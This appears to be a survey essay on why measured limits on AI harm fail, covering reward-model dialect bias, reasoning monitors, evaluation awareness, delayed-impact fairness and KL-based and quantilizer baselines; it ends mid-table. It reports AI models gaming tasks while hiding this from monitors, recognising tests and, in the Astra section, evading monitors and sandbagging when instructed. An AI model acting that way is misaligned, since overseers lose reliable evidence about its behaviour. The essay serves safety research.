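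*Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 reward models on prompts and answers that software had translated into African American English. On the translated text, all 17 were worse at predicting which of two answers people preferred, by four percentage points on average, and all gave the translated answers lower scores. Developers who train a language model with such a reward model may reinforce a bias against the dialect while they remove overt racism.

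But the evidence for lower scores depends heavily on machine translations. When Mire and colleagues used text written by people, nine of the 17 reward models scored African American English significantly higher than standard English, and six scored it lower. Odd wording in the translations could explain much of the original difference.

### Penalties on written reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they act or answer. This text often reveals *specification gaming*, or *reward hacking*: scoring well on the stated measure while defeating its purpose. For example, a model given a coding task may write that it will make the tests pass without fixing the program. Developers can have a second model read the reasoning and flag such plans, and can then penalise the first model for each one.

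Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI tried this in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025). After limited training with the penalty, the model was more capable and gamed its tasks less. After too much, it still gamed its tasks at a significant rate, but its reasoning no longer revealed the intention. Flags from the monitoring model would have become rarer in both cases, because the trained model gamed less in the first and its gaming was harder to detect in the second.

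Google got a similar result by accident in a small training run, where a penalty meant for shortcuts also affected the model's written reasoning. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes the run, which did not contribute to any model that Google released. The details are in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which Cheng quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) on the forum LessWrong.

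Over the course of training, words related to gaming the task became 61% less frequent in the reasoning. Meanwhile, the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Features of the solutions that usually go with shortcuts became 26% more common. If those features track the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 at the start of training the figures are roughly:

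| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| All shortcuts | 100 | 126 |
| Shortcuts mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Shortcuts not mentioned | 11 | 46 |

Shortcuts had probably become more common, but anyone who relied on the wording would have thought they had fallen by more than half. On these figures, the number of shortcuts the model mentioned fell by only about a tenth, so most of the 61% drop in related words must have come from something else, such as briefer mentions, or fewer mentions of shortcuts the model considered but did not take.

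Some shortcuts already went unmentioned before the penalty had any effect (the starting figure was 11.2%), so training could make an existing pattern more common without the model planning anything.

### How much these experiments establish

Google also did a similar run in which the reasoning was hidden from the penalty, and words related to gaming stayed at about the same level throughout. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop in those words. It is weaker evidence that the penalty caused the rise in shortcuts, because shortcuts that earn reward often become more common during training anyway. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* found this across a range of openly available models.

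The same study found that reasoning can become misleading even if nobody penalises its content. Some training runs included a KL penalty, which keeps a model close to its starting point. Models in these runs still learned to game their tasks, but their reasoning described an honest attempt to solve the problem. The study compared these runs with others that had no KL penalty, so the penalty probably caused the misleading reasoning. One possible explanation is that the original model usually wrote about honest attempts, so similar reasoning kept the penalty low. A developer can therefore make a model's reasoning less reliable as evidence without trying to control what it contains.

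It is harder to say whether a less capable model would have done the same. Baker and colleagues found that the amount of training mattered, which fits the idea that a longer search is more likely to find a way to produce the behaviour without its visible sign. But training one model more is not the same as using a more capable model, and Google's result comes from a single small run.

A model's ability to control the wording of its own reasoning is also relevant. Cheng reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro, an older model, scores higher on a test of this ability than any current model, and that weaker Gemini models also outscore OpenAI's. This suggests that the ability depends at least partly on how a company trains its models and does not simply rise with general capability.

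The dialect studies are also mixed on this point. The trend towards more covert bias in larger models was found in models that are very small by today's standards. Haq and Saldías cite another study in which larger models tended to show more implicit bias, but it also used older models, such as GPT-4 and Llama 2. Törnberg found the same direction of bias in every model, from GPT-4.1-nano to GPT-5, so a model clearly does not need to be highly capable to pass a test on names and do badly on dialect.

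### Keeping some measurements out of training

The main reply to this problem is to choose some signs that training never rewards or penalises. Training is then much less likely to separate those signs from the behaviour. The parcel company could promise that near-miss reports will never affect anyone's pay and use them only to learn where the danger is. It could then try to reduce near misses by other means, such as longer delivery windows, and check whether the reports fall.

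Google cites its accidental result as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning. A developer who follows this rule can still penalise a shortcut that appears in the finished work, or fix the tests that let it succeed. The developer can then read the reasoning as a separate check on whether the fix worked.

Seldonian algorithms hold back data for their safety test, but the test can still use the same measure as training. HC-RLHF, for example, tests the language model on new prompts but scores its answers with the cost model used in training. The test therefore gives no protection if the language model has learned to produce harmful answers that the cost model scores as harmless.

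Once a developer trains a system to keep a measure of its outputs within a limit, that measure is no longer an independent sign of the harm. A second measure, left out of training, can reveal that the limit has stopped protecting people, but training does not work to keep this second measure low.

A developer who keeps a measure out of training therefore gives up some improvement in the model, a loss that Baker and colleagues call a "monitorability tax". In their experiment, light pressure on the reasoning improved the model. But it is hard to tell when the pressure has become too much, because the flags become rarer whether the pressure is light or excessive.

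Keeping a test out of training can also prolong harm to the people it concerns. Suppose a developer trains a model to rate tweets fairly one at a time and keeps side-by-side comparisons as an independent test. The test then shows that the model treats speakers of African American English worse. The most direct remedy would be to train on those comparisons, but they would then no longer be an independent test, and somebody would have to build a new one to learn whether the training worked. If the developer doesn't train on them, the harm continues until somebody finds another remedy.

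New tests can be hard to find. Hofmann, Kondapally, Mire and Abdullah, each with colleagues, all used the same published collection of tweets in African American English with standard English translations. A developer who trained on that collection could improve the results of all four kinds of test at once, and it would then be hard to tell from any of them whether the bias was gone.

A measure can also influence the outcome without entering the training algorithm. If a company trains 32 versions of a model and releases the one whose reasoning mentions the fewest shortcuts, it may pick the best-behaved version or just the one that mentions its shortcuts least. This applies much less pressure than training does, because choosing one of 32 versions conveys at most five bits, while a training penalty can act on every answer. But if the company chooses this way at every release and keeps the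 training methods that did well, it adds a little more pressure each time.

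## Harm outside the occasions that are measured

A measure that nobody trains against can still mislead if the system behaves differently when it is being measured. An estimate from a sample relies on the measured occasions resembling the rest. The parcel company could get a good estimate of speeding across the fleet by putting trackers in one van in ten, as long as the tracked vans do the same work as the others. But if the planning program can identify the tracked vans, it can give them the easy routes, so that the speeding happens in the others.

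Write m for the rate of harm on measured occasions, u for the rate on unmeasured ones, and q for the share of occasions that anyone measures. The overall rate of harm is

q·m + (1 − q)·u

and the limit applies only to m. An optimizer that can't tell the two kinds of occasion apart has to behave the same way on both, so m and u are equal on average and a limit on one is a limit on the other. An optimizer that can tell them apart can choose m and u separately. It can keep m at zero and let u be whatever earns the most reward. With one van in ten tracked, a perfect record is compatible with speeding on 90% of all shifts. Taking more measurements of the same kind only gives a more precise estimate of m, and the Seldonian guarantee is likewise a guarantee about m.

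Recognition is usually imperfect. Suppose a system spots a measured occasion with probability s and mistakes an unmeasured occasion for a measured one with probability f. It behaves well whenever it suspects measurement and otherwise does harm at rate b. Then m = (1 − s)·b and u = (1 − f)·b, so a limit of ε on m still allows

u = ε · (1 − f) / (1 − s)

up to a maximum of 1 − f. If f is 10% and the limit is 1%, the result is:

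| Chance of spotting a measured occasion | Highest unmeasured rate of harm |
|---|---|
| 10% (no better than guessing) | 1% |
| 50% | 1.8% |
| 90% | 9% |
| 99% | 90% |

A modest ability to recognise measurement therefore does modest damage, while near-perfect recognition makes the limit almost worthless.

### Organisms that played dead

A digital organism is a small computer program that copies itself with occasional random errors, so a population of them evolves. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman et al., 2018) collects anecdotes from researchers who work with such systems. In one, Charles Ofria was studying how organisms cope with high mutation rates. Organisms in this system could run faster, and so replicate faster, by performing certain tasks. Ofria wanted to remove that advantage to study robustness to mutation on its own.

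Whenever a mutation occurred, the system paused and measured the mutant's replication rate in a separate test environment. It eliminated any mutant that replicated faster than its parent. Replication rates stopped rising at first, as expected, but later began to climb again. Ofria found that the test environment always supplied the same inputs, and that the organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received them.

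Ofria then drew the test inputs from the same random distribution that the organisms met in their normal environment. This helped, but replication rates still rose because the organisms had begun to perform the speed-up tasks only some of the time. An organism that performed a task half the time had a 50% chance of looking slow and passing the test, after which it could replicate faster. Requiring ten independent trials instead of one would let such an organism through only about once in 1,000 attempts, but one that performed the task a tenth of the time would still pass about 35% of the time.

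Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking replication rates along each line of descent and eliminating, in real time, any organism that would have replicated faster than its ancestors. He measured the organisms in the environment where they lived, so there was no separate test for them to recognise.

Even an accidental regularity can let a system pass a test without having the ability being tested. In another anecdote, researchers wanted to evolve neural networks that could learn during their lifetimes which items were poisonous. The experiment always presented food and poison alternately, so the networks evolved to alternate between eating and not eating, whatever was in front of them. Randomising the order solved the problem. Because the collection consists of surprising stories, it can show that such things happen but not how often.

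### Volkswagen's diesel cars

Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected an emissions test and turned the emission controls fully on only during the test. The US Environmental Protection Agency gives the official figures in *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. About 590,000 cars sold in the United States, from model years 2009 to 2016, had the software. They met the limits in the laboratory, but on the road those with 2.0-litre engines emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, which are a serious health concern, and those with 3.0-litre engines emitted up to nine times the permitted amount. The Congressional Research Service (2016) gave a reported worldwide total of 11 million affected vehicles.

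The laboratory tests correctly measured the cars' low emissions during testing, and repeating them would have given the same result. The software had been in use since the 2009 model year, but the EPA did not issue its first notice of violation until September 2015. A week later, the agency announced that it would add screening for such software to its oversight of manufacturers.

The optimizer in this case was a firm, and its people could be held responsible. In January 2017, Volkswagen agreed to plead guilty to three criminal charges and pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty, plus $1.5 billion to settle civil claims that included customs fraud. Such penalties can make cheating unprofitable even when most of it goes unmeasured, provided the firm expects that somebody may eventually check its behaviour outside the test.

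### Language models that recognise tests

Tests of language models depend on the same assumption about measured occasions. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked for signs that six open-weight models, with 7 to 49 billion parameters, distinguish tests from ordinary use. They first compared each model's internal activity on 16 pairs of prompts. In one prompt of each pair they told the model that it was talking to a real user, and in the other that it was talking to an AI evaluator. They then used the average difference in activity as a direction for separating real conversations from questions in an honesty test.

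At each model's best layer, this method correctly ranked a random conversation against a random test question more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But the models rarely mentioned being tested. A separate model judged 3,000 answers from each and found no sign of such awareness in at least 93.9% of each model's answers. The internal signal also poorly predicted which prompts would lead a model to mention a test. For four of the six models, its correlation with such mentions was no higher than a random direction's.

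This mismatch may mean that models often recognise a test without mentioning it, or that the internal signal is picking up something else. Some of the 70% could come from differences in subject and style between benchmark questions and real conversations. When Heidari and colleagues pushed the internal activity of several models towards the "evaluator" side, the models mentioned being tested more often, so the signal has at least something to do with the idea of a test. But the experiment measured what models say about tests, not whether they behave worse when they think nobody is testing them.

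The problem also arises with larger commercial models. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it reported a new test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task goes beyond the target it is permitted to work on. It said that the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, tested without the safeguards used in its public release, did so in 48% of cases, and that Astra did so in none. But OpenAI says in the model's safety document, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), that evaluation awareness limits what its alignment results can show, and that an absence of failures in tests does not establish reliability in other settings.

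Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, also examined Astra. The news site Forkast reports that Apollo found evaluation awareness in 41.1% of samples when the model reasoned at high effort. Transformer, a publication that covers AI, quotes Apollo's conclusion that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests "do not provide substantial evidence" about whether the model is aligned.

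Apollo could set aside those samples and look only at the other 58.9% if models always mentioned the tests they recognise, but the mismatch in the open-weight models gives some reason to doubt that they do. OpenAI also found that Astra is better than Sol at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, and less likely to include incriminating information there. Recognition makes good results less informative, but not necessarily false, because a model may recognise a test and still behave exactly as it would anywhere else.

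One response is to build tests from ordinary work. In an OpenAI simulation using more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. Such tasks should be harder to tell from normal use than invented scenarios, although a simulation may still contain clues that it is a test.

Another response is to measure the system in use, as Ofria eventually did. OpenAI now monitors all external use in which Astra operates tools. This removes the gap between tested and untested occasions, but any harm the monitor misses still goes uncounted. When OpenAI instructed Astra to evade monitoring, the model could deliberately underperform in tests without being detected, and it sometimes evaded the company's internal monitors during sabotage tasks. These results do not show that the model does so without being instructed.

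### Recognition without intelligence

Random mutation produced some of Ofria's organisms that stopped replicating on certain inputs, and the screening removed their competitors. This happened without the organisms understanding anything about tests. It required only a recognisable cue, many attempts and a reward for responding to the cue. Recognising a test is therefore not in itself a sign of intelligence, and a limit can fail in this way even with a very simple system.

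This complicates the claim that capability is the cause, but capability is still part of the explanation. A longer search is one way for an optimizer to become more capable, and the organisms' replication rates rose only after a period of evolution. Systems also differ in how much exposure to a test they need. The organisms evolved under the same test generation after generation. Volkswagen's engineers could learn about the test in advance, and a language model may recognise a test it has never seen because it has read about similar ones. Heidari and colleagues found that the internal distinction was already present in two models before any fine-tuning and became clearer after the first stage. Changing the test inputs would have delayed the organisms, but it gives less protection against a system that can recognise tests in general.

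Studies disagree on whether recognition grows steadily with a model's size. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) reports a predictable increase across 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters, but it left out the Qwen family because Qwen's results were anomalous. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) included Qwen 2.5 and found no steady trend. On the same 0.5-to-1 scale as the sorting test above, Qwen 2.5's score rose from 0.71 for the smallest model to 0.79 at three billion parameters, then fell to 0.69 at seven billion and partly recovered at larger sizes. In the Gemma 2 family, the score fell from 0.76 at two billion parameters to 0.59 at 27 billion.

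These scores measure how easily researchers can read the distinction from a particular part of the network. A larger model might represent it in a more complicated way, so a falling score does not prove that the model is worse at recognising tests. All of these models are also much weaker than Astra.

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a sequel to the collection by Lehman and colleagues, argues more broadly that the abilities of modern models can "supercharge" the old failures. It presents 26 anecdotes, 16 of them newly documented by the researchers involved. The anecdotes show that such failures still occur, but they cannot establish a trend without comparable counts for weaker and stronger systems.

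### Harm that comes later

A statistic calculated too soon can also miss harm. *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu, Dean and colleagues, 2018) studies a bank that lends to two groups and must satisfy a fairness rule when it makes its decisions. One such rule requires the bank to lend to the same share of each group. Whether a loan helps or harms a borrower becomes clear only later, when the borrower repays or defaults.

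The average change in a group's credit scores is

Δμ = Σ π(x) · τ(x) · Δ(x)

where π(x) is the share of the group with score x, τ(x) is the probability that the bank lends to someone with that score, and Δ(x) is the expected change in the score of a person who gets a loan. In the paper's simulation, repaying raises a borrower's score by 75 points and defaulting lowers it by 150. A borrower who repays with probability ρ can therefore expect a change of 75ρ − 150(1 − ρ), which is positive only if ρ is above two thirds.

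If the bank loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan, it profits on average only from borrowers whose chance of repaying is above 80%. When it maximizes profit, it lends only to people who can expect to benefit.

Liu and colleagues used 301,536 credit scores from 2003 to study an equal-lending rule, which requires a bank to lend to the same share of each group. The population was 18% Black and 82% white. The bank could equalise its lending rates by refusing profitable white applicants or by accepting more Black applicants. Refusing white applicants would have cost more because the white group was much larger, so the bank lent to many more Black applicants, including people who were likely to default. The gap in lending rates fell to zero, but the Black group's average credit score also fell, and the group that the rule was supposed to help was worse off than if the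 bank had maximised profit without it.

The result depends on the bank's costs. When a default cost ten times what a repaid loan earned, the bank lent so cautiously that the same rule did not lower the Black group's average score. A different rule, which requires the bank to lend to the same share of would-be repayers in each group, did not lower it in either simulation. However, Liu and colleagues proved that each rule can lead to improvement, stagnation or decline, depending on the conditions, so neither is always safer.

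This simple model covers one round of lending, treats a refused loan as having no effect on the applicant, and uses credit scores as a proxy for financial well-being. But the bank in it can satisfy the rule in full and still cause harm, without recognising a test or hiding anything. The harm occurs because neither the rule nor the bank's profit properly reflects what happens to borrowers.

Better information can even make such a rule less protective. Liu and colleagues found that fairness rules are less likely to cause harm when a bank underestimates how likely the disadvantaged group is to repay. The bank then lends that group too little, and a rule that makes it lend more corrects the mistake. Once the bank estimates repayment accurately, the same rule may push lending past the point where borrowers benefit. Accurate estimates would also lead the bank to lend more to the group without any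 rule, so better information is not itself the problem.

### Putting the limit on later consequences

Liu and colleagues suggest aiming directly at the borrowers' outcomes, but this requires a model of how loans affect them. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (Weber, Metevier and colleagues, 2022) introduced a Seldonian algorithm that limits unfair long-term effects. The same group's *Beyond Prediction* (2025) introduced THEIA, which can limit any measurable later consequence. It learns from records of what happened after an earlier model made its predictions, without needing a theory of why it happened.

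The constraint has the form

g(θ) = E[R | c] − τ ≤ 0

where θ is the new model, R is the measured consequence for a person (lower is better), c picks out a group, and τ is the most that the user will tolerate. THEIA promises to return a model that breaches this limit with probability at most δ.

The difficulty is that the records show the consequences of the old model's predictions, while the limit is on the new model's. THEIA deals with this by reweighting each record:

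estimated consequence = (new model's probability of that prediction ÷ old model's probability) × observed consequence

If the old model approved a certain kind of applicant 50% of the time and the new one would approve them 80% of the time, each approved applicant of that kind counts 1.6 times and each rejected one 0.4 times. On average, the weighted records then match what would have happened under the new model. THEIA uses estimates from these weighted records to choose and test a candidate model in the usual Seldonian way.

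Weber and colleagues tested THEIA on records of young people leaving foster care in the United States. The model predicted whether each person would have a full-time job, and two limits required its consequences for each of two racial groups to be no worse than the old model's. With a permitted failure rate of 10%, every model that THEIA returned met both limits, while models trained with standard fairness rules never met both. THEIA needed about an eighth of the available data to return a model 90% of the time. With little data, its models' predictions were slightly less accurate than those of the other methods.

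However, Weber and colleagues generated the consequences in this experiment with a formula that combined the model's prediction with random noise. The experiment therefore supports the mathematics but does not show that THEIA has prevented harm to anyone. The failure of the standard methods is also unsurprising, because they were not required to limit later consequences.

The guarantee depends on several assumptions:

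- **The old model sometimes made every prediction the new one might make.** If it never approved a certain kind of applicant, the records contain no evidence about what approval would do to them.
- **A prediction has the same consequences whichever model makes it.** An approved loan must affect the borrower in the same way under both models.
- **The records are independent and still representative.** THEIA also met its limits in a lending experiment in which society changed after the data were collected, but Weber and colleagues leave a guarantee for changing relationships to future work.
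- **The statistical test is valid.** The conditions are the same as for other Seldonian algorithms.

Measuring a harm that takes ten years to appear also requires records at least ten years old, and the third assumption may be doubtful for records that old. Because each record concerns one person, the method can miss harm that arises only when a system affects many people at once, such as a rise in house prices after a bank lends more to everybody.

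The first assumption matters most when the optimizer is more capable. THEIA can search for better ways to choose among predictions the old model already made, and its guarantee holds however good that search is. Its data provide no evidence about new kinds of action. Even among familiar predictions, a candidate that differs greatly from the old model gives some records very large weights, which widens the margin of error and usually makes the candidate fail the test. THEIA therefore tends to return models fairly close to the old one, whose consequences people have already seen.

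## Limits on how far a model may move from a trusted baseline

A limit on a harm works only if somebody has thought of the harm and found a way to measure it. Designers who cannot list every harm can instead require the optimized policy to stay close to a *baseline*, a policy whose behaviour people already trust. The parcel company could use its human dispatchers as the baseline. If the dispatchers rarely choose dangerous schedules and the planning program has to choose much as they do, nobody needs to know every way a schedule can injure people. How well this works depends on how the designers define "close".

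### KL divergence and a rare disaster

Developers of language models usually measure closeness by KL divergence. For a policy π and a baseline π₀, it is

KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(a) · ln(π(a) / π₀(a))

The sum runs over every possible action a, which for a chatbot means every possible answer. Each term compares how likely the action is under the two policies and weights the result by how often the new policy takes that action. The total is measured in *nats* and is zero if the policies are identical.

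In RLHF, the baseline is normally the model as it was before reinforcement learning, and training maximizes

E[R] − β · KL(π‖π₀)

where R is the reward model's score and β is the price of moving away. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, give the main reason for the penalty: a reward model always has errors, and they should be smaller on answers like those it learned from.

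Suppose the baseline takes a disastrous action once in a billion decisions. A new policy takes it 1% of the time and otherwise behaves as before. The distance between them is

0.01 · ln(0.01 / 0.000000001) + 0.99 · ln(0.99) ≈ 0.15 nats

The action has become ten million times as likely, but the natural logarithm of ten million is only about 16, and that figure is weighted by the 1% chance that the policy takes the action. The total, 0.15 nats, is very small by the standards of language models. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments with limits of 10 and 20 nats per conversation. If a conversation counts as one decision, a limit of 10 nats would allow the policy to take the disastrous action about half the time.

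A penalty on distance from the baseline can also weaken as the optimizer improves. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the best policy under the standard objective, which multiplies each baseline probability by exp(R/β), where R is the score and β is the strength of the penalty, and rescales the results to add up to one. This policy takes the disastrous action about 1% of the time if that action scores 16β more than everything else, and about 99% of the time if it scores 25β more. So if a better optimizer finds a higher-scoring version of a rare action, the policy can go from almost never taking it to almost always taking it, with no change in β.

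One strength of KL divergence is that it becomes infinite if the optimizer gives any probability to an action the baseline never takes. Cohen and colleagues show that total variation distance, which measures how much probability has moved between actions, lacks this property. Under a limit on total variation distance, the optimizer moves probability only to the actions with the highest reward, even if a perfectly trustworthy baseline would never take them.

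A stricter rule limits the ratio of each action's probability to its probability under the baseline. If that ratio can be at most ten, the disastrous action has a probability of at most one in a hundred million.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), built this rule into a design for an AI system in 2015. MIRI's announcement, *New paper* (2015), describes a *quantilizer* as a system that ranks the baseline's actions by expected score and picks at random from the top fraction q. A 0.1-quantilizer for the parcel company would rank the dispatchers' possible schedules by expected deliveries and pick one from the best tenth, with probability proportional to how often the dispatchers would choose it.

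If D(a) is the baseline's probability of action a, the quantilizer's probability P(a) is D(a)/q for actions in the top fraction and zero for the rest, apart from a possible tie at the threshold. So P(a) ≤ D(a)/q for every action. Now let c(a) be any cost that is never negative. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

Σ P(a)·c(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σ D(a)·c(a)

The expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times the baseline's. If the dispatchers' schedules cause an average of 0.001 injuries per shift, a 0.1-quantilizer's schedules cause an average of at most 0.01.

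The derivation doesn't depend on how the system ranks actions, so the bound holds however good the ranking is and however badly the system's objective reflects what people want. It also covers costs that nobody has measured or thought of, because it limits the harm itself and not just a measured quantity, as a speed limit does.

Taylor also proved that no other method gets a higher expected score while giving the same guarantee. A method that makes some action more than ten times as likely as the baseline does breaks the guarantee if that action causes all the harm. Within the tenfold cap, the way to get the highest expected score is to give the highest-scoring actions as much probability as the cap allows.

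A commenter on *Explained simply quantilizers* points out that drawing several answers from a language model and returning the best is a simple approximation of a quantilizer. With N draws, no answer can become more than N times as likely, because it has to appear in one of the draws to be returned. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, cites an upper bound on this method's KL divergence from the baseline, ln N − (N − 1)/N, which is about 1.4 nats for ten draws. The KL divergence of best-of-ten may therefore be nine times that of the policy that took the disastrous action 1% of the time, yet best-of-ten is at least a million times less likely to take that action.

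The bound is useful only for harms that the baseline rarely causes. In the safety-filter experiment described earlier, 9.1% of answers were unsafe with a single draw, so a bound of 256 times that rate exceeds 100% and rules nothing out. Smaller fractions also require more draws, and picking from the top millionth takes about a million. Training a model to act as a quantilizer would avoid the repeated draws, but a contributor to a discussion on the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation, calls this an open problem.

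### Where the bound gives little protection

Because the guarantee is relative to the baseline, an unsafe baseline can make a quantilizer very unsafe. If the dispatchers skip rest breaks in 10% of their schedules, and these schedules deliver the most parcels, a 0.1-quantilizer will skip breaks every day.

Repeated use makes this worse. Suppose the real danger comes from skipping breaks five days in a row. If the dispatchers decide each day independently, they skip all five about once in 100,000 weeks. The quantilizer does it every week, although it makes no single day's choice more than ten times as likely as the dispatchers do.

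If harm adds up from day to day, total harm is still at most ten times the baseline's. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* uses an assumption of this kind to extend the method to tasks with many steps, and gives an efficient algorithm. If harm comes from a combination of actions, the company could pick from the top tenth of the dispatchers' whole weekly plans. This restores the tenfold bound for the week but allows less improvement in deliveries.

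When the stakes are large, a tenfold increase in the risk of a disaster may be unacceptable even if the original risk was small. The baseline's actions may also have large hidden benefits that offset their hidden harms, and a quantilizer might lose those benefits while still causing the harms.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, calculated how the guarantee depends on the range of possible hidden effects. Suppose the baseline's hidden effects average −1. If hidden effects are never positive, those of a 0.1-quantilizer can average no worse than −10. If an action can have a hidden benefit of up to 100, the worst possible average is −910, because the other nine tenths of the baseline's actions might each have a hidden benefit of 100. If hidden effects have no limit in either direction, only exact imitation of the baseline has any guarantee.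 *When to use quantilization* suggests that this last case is the right model for a fully general, autonomous AI system, whose actions could have very large effects in both directions.

Carey also tested quantilizers on three simple games, using recordings of people playing them. In each game, a system trained only on a flawed score exploited the flaw. In pinball, for example, it trapped the ball between two bumpers. Quantilizers did better than these systems in all three games, but they clearly beat plain imitation only in the game where the system controlled a hopping robot. They did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two, including pinball, the only game to which the theoretical guarantee applied. That guarantee limits how bad a quantilizer can be, but it doesn't imply that a quantilizer will do better than the people it copies.

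### When the reward can be wildly wrong

How much a KL limit helps depends on how extreme the reward model's errors can be. Kwa and colleagues treat the model's score as true usefulness plus an error. The score is *heavy-tailed* under the baseline if the chance of a score above t falls more slowly than any exponential as t grows. They prove that, in this case, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average score while staying arbitrarily close to the baseline.

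Their construction picks a very high score t and produces answers above it with probability c/t, which raises the average score by about c or more. Suppose the baseline scores above t with probability 1/t³, and c is 10:

| Target score t | Chance under the baseline | Chance under the new policy | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 10⁹ | 1% | 0.15 nats |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 10¹⁸ | 0.001% | 0.0003 nats |

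The first row has the same probabilities as the disastrous action above. A policy that aims for a higher score moves less far from the baseline, because it has to give extreme answers less often. If high scores became exponentially rarer instead, that distance would not shrink to zero.

As the model's distance from the baseline shrinks, its true usefulness falls back to the baseline's level, provided that usefulness itself is not heavy-tailed. Its score can still rise without limit. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. It is dangerous only if the rare high-scoring answers are also very harmful.

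They also show that if errors are light-tailed and unrelated to usefulness, and usefulness has no upper limit, then lowering the penalty on distance from the baseline far enough can raise usefulness to any level. However, they acknowledge that errors and usefulness seem to be related in practice.

To see which case applies to real systems, they examined two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. They scored 30,000 random sequences of text with each model and 16,000 chatbot-written sequences with the larger one. The scores looked mostly light-tailed, although the larger model's results on random text were ambiguous. They also searched for text that the larger model would score very highly. Using the best text they found 1% of the time would have moved a model 13.35 nats from its baseline and raised the average score by less than 0.03, which is very little for such a large move.

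This is reassuring about those two models, but the search covered only a tiny share of possible texts. Other rewards may behave differently. Financial returns, for example, are heavy-tailed, so a trading agent rewarded by profit could have the problem. Capping its reward would prevent this, but gains or losses beyond the cap would then have no effect on the reward. The theorem also shows only that such policies exist, and training may not produce them.

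### When the baseline is a learned imitation

Designers rarely have the trusted policy itself, so they use an imitation of it as the baseline. For a language model, this is usually a network trained to predict what people write. Cohen and colleagues show that a policy can be close to the imitation without being close to the people it imitates. Suppose people would never take a certain action, but the imitation gives it a chance of one in a billion because its training data don't rule it out. A policy that takes the action 1% of the time is then only about 0.15 nats from the imitation, though it is infinitely far from the people.

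Their main theorem concerns an ideal imitator that considers every possible computer program as an explanation of people's behaviour and gives shorter programs more weight. For any program that fits the data, there is another that behaves identically until a new kind of event occurs and then pursues reward, so past data cannot distinguish the two. If the second program is Δ bits longer, its weight is lower by a factor of 2^Δ but remains above zero.

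An optimizer can wait for the new event and then behave like the second program. Its total divergence from the baseline is at most Δ bits (about 0.7Δ nats), however long it continues. Since a simple event and a simple goal take few bits to describe, Δ can be small. More training data help only by leaving fewer simple events that have never happened, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this happens extraordinarily slowly.

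No real model is an ideal imitator of this kind, so they tested part of the argument on Mixtral, an open language model. An agent built on Mixtral played a teacher in a conversation, and Mixtral itself played the student. A separate model scored how positive the student's replies were, and that score was the agent's reward. The agent's design guaranteed that its total distance from Mixtral over the conversation stayed within 10 or 20 nats.

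With a limit of 20 nats of divergence from the baseline, the agent used much of its budget at the start to switch to silence. The student then stayed silent too, and an empty reply received a neutral score of 0.5. Once both were silent, staying silent used almost none of the remaining budget. Agents with 10 nats did the same less consistently. When GPT-3.5 compared transcripts, it preferred Mixtral's teaching to the 20-nat agent's 89% of the time and to the 10-nat agent's 85% of the time.

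A policy 10 nats from the human data could behave in a way that appears in about one in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that silent teachers are that common, so the agent was probably further from people than from Mixtral. The experiment supports the idea that an optimizer can switch an imitator to simple, non-human behaviour with little divergence from the imitator, but it does not show that an agent would do anything catastrophic.

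Stating the limit as an average per token can be misleading, because a small average distance from the baseline can still allow a complete change of behaviour. Over a transcript of 256 tokens (the short pieces of text that a model writes one at a time), a total budget of 20 nats is less than 0.1 nats per token. When Cohen and colleagues made conversations longer without raising the total budget, the allowance per token fell further, yet empty replies were as common as before with 10 nats and more common with 20.

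One proposal is a more cautious imitator that gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible explanation of the data assigns to it. Because the explanations disagree, these probabilities usually add up to less than one, and the remainder is the probability that the system asks a person for help. If the true explanation is among the plausible ones, the imitator is never more likely to take an action than the people it imitates. Any policy whose KL divergence from the imitator is within a given limit is then within the same limit of those people's behaviour. Nobody yet knows how to build a practical version, so the proposal remains untested.

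### Comparing where policies end up

Small changes to individual actions can add up. In a simulation of a diabetes patient, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (*Correlated Proxies*, 2024) found that a policy giving slightly less insulin at each step stayed close to the baseline action by action, but the patient's blood sugar moved far outside the healthy range. They propose comparing *occupancy measures* instead, which record how often each policy reaches each state and takes each action there. The two comparisons are the same for a chatbot that gives a single answer, but they can differ for agents that take many steps.

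They also replace KL divergence with *chi-squared divergence*, which averages the ratio between the two probabilities instead of its logarithm:

χ² = E[π/π₀ − 1]

where the average is over what the new policy does. A 0.1-quantilizer has a KL divergence of 2.3 nats, a chi-squared divergence of 9 and a maximum ratio of 10. Limits set at those values allow very different behaviour:

| Limit | Highest chance of an action that the baseline takes once in a billion decisions |
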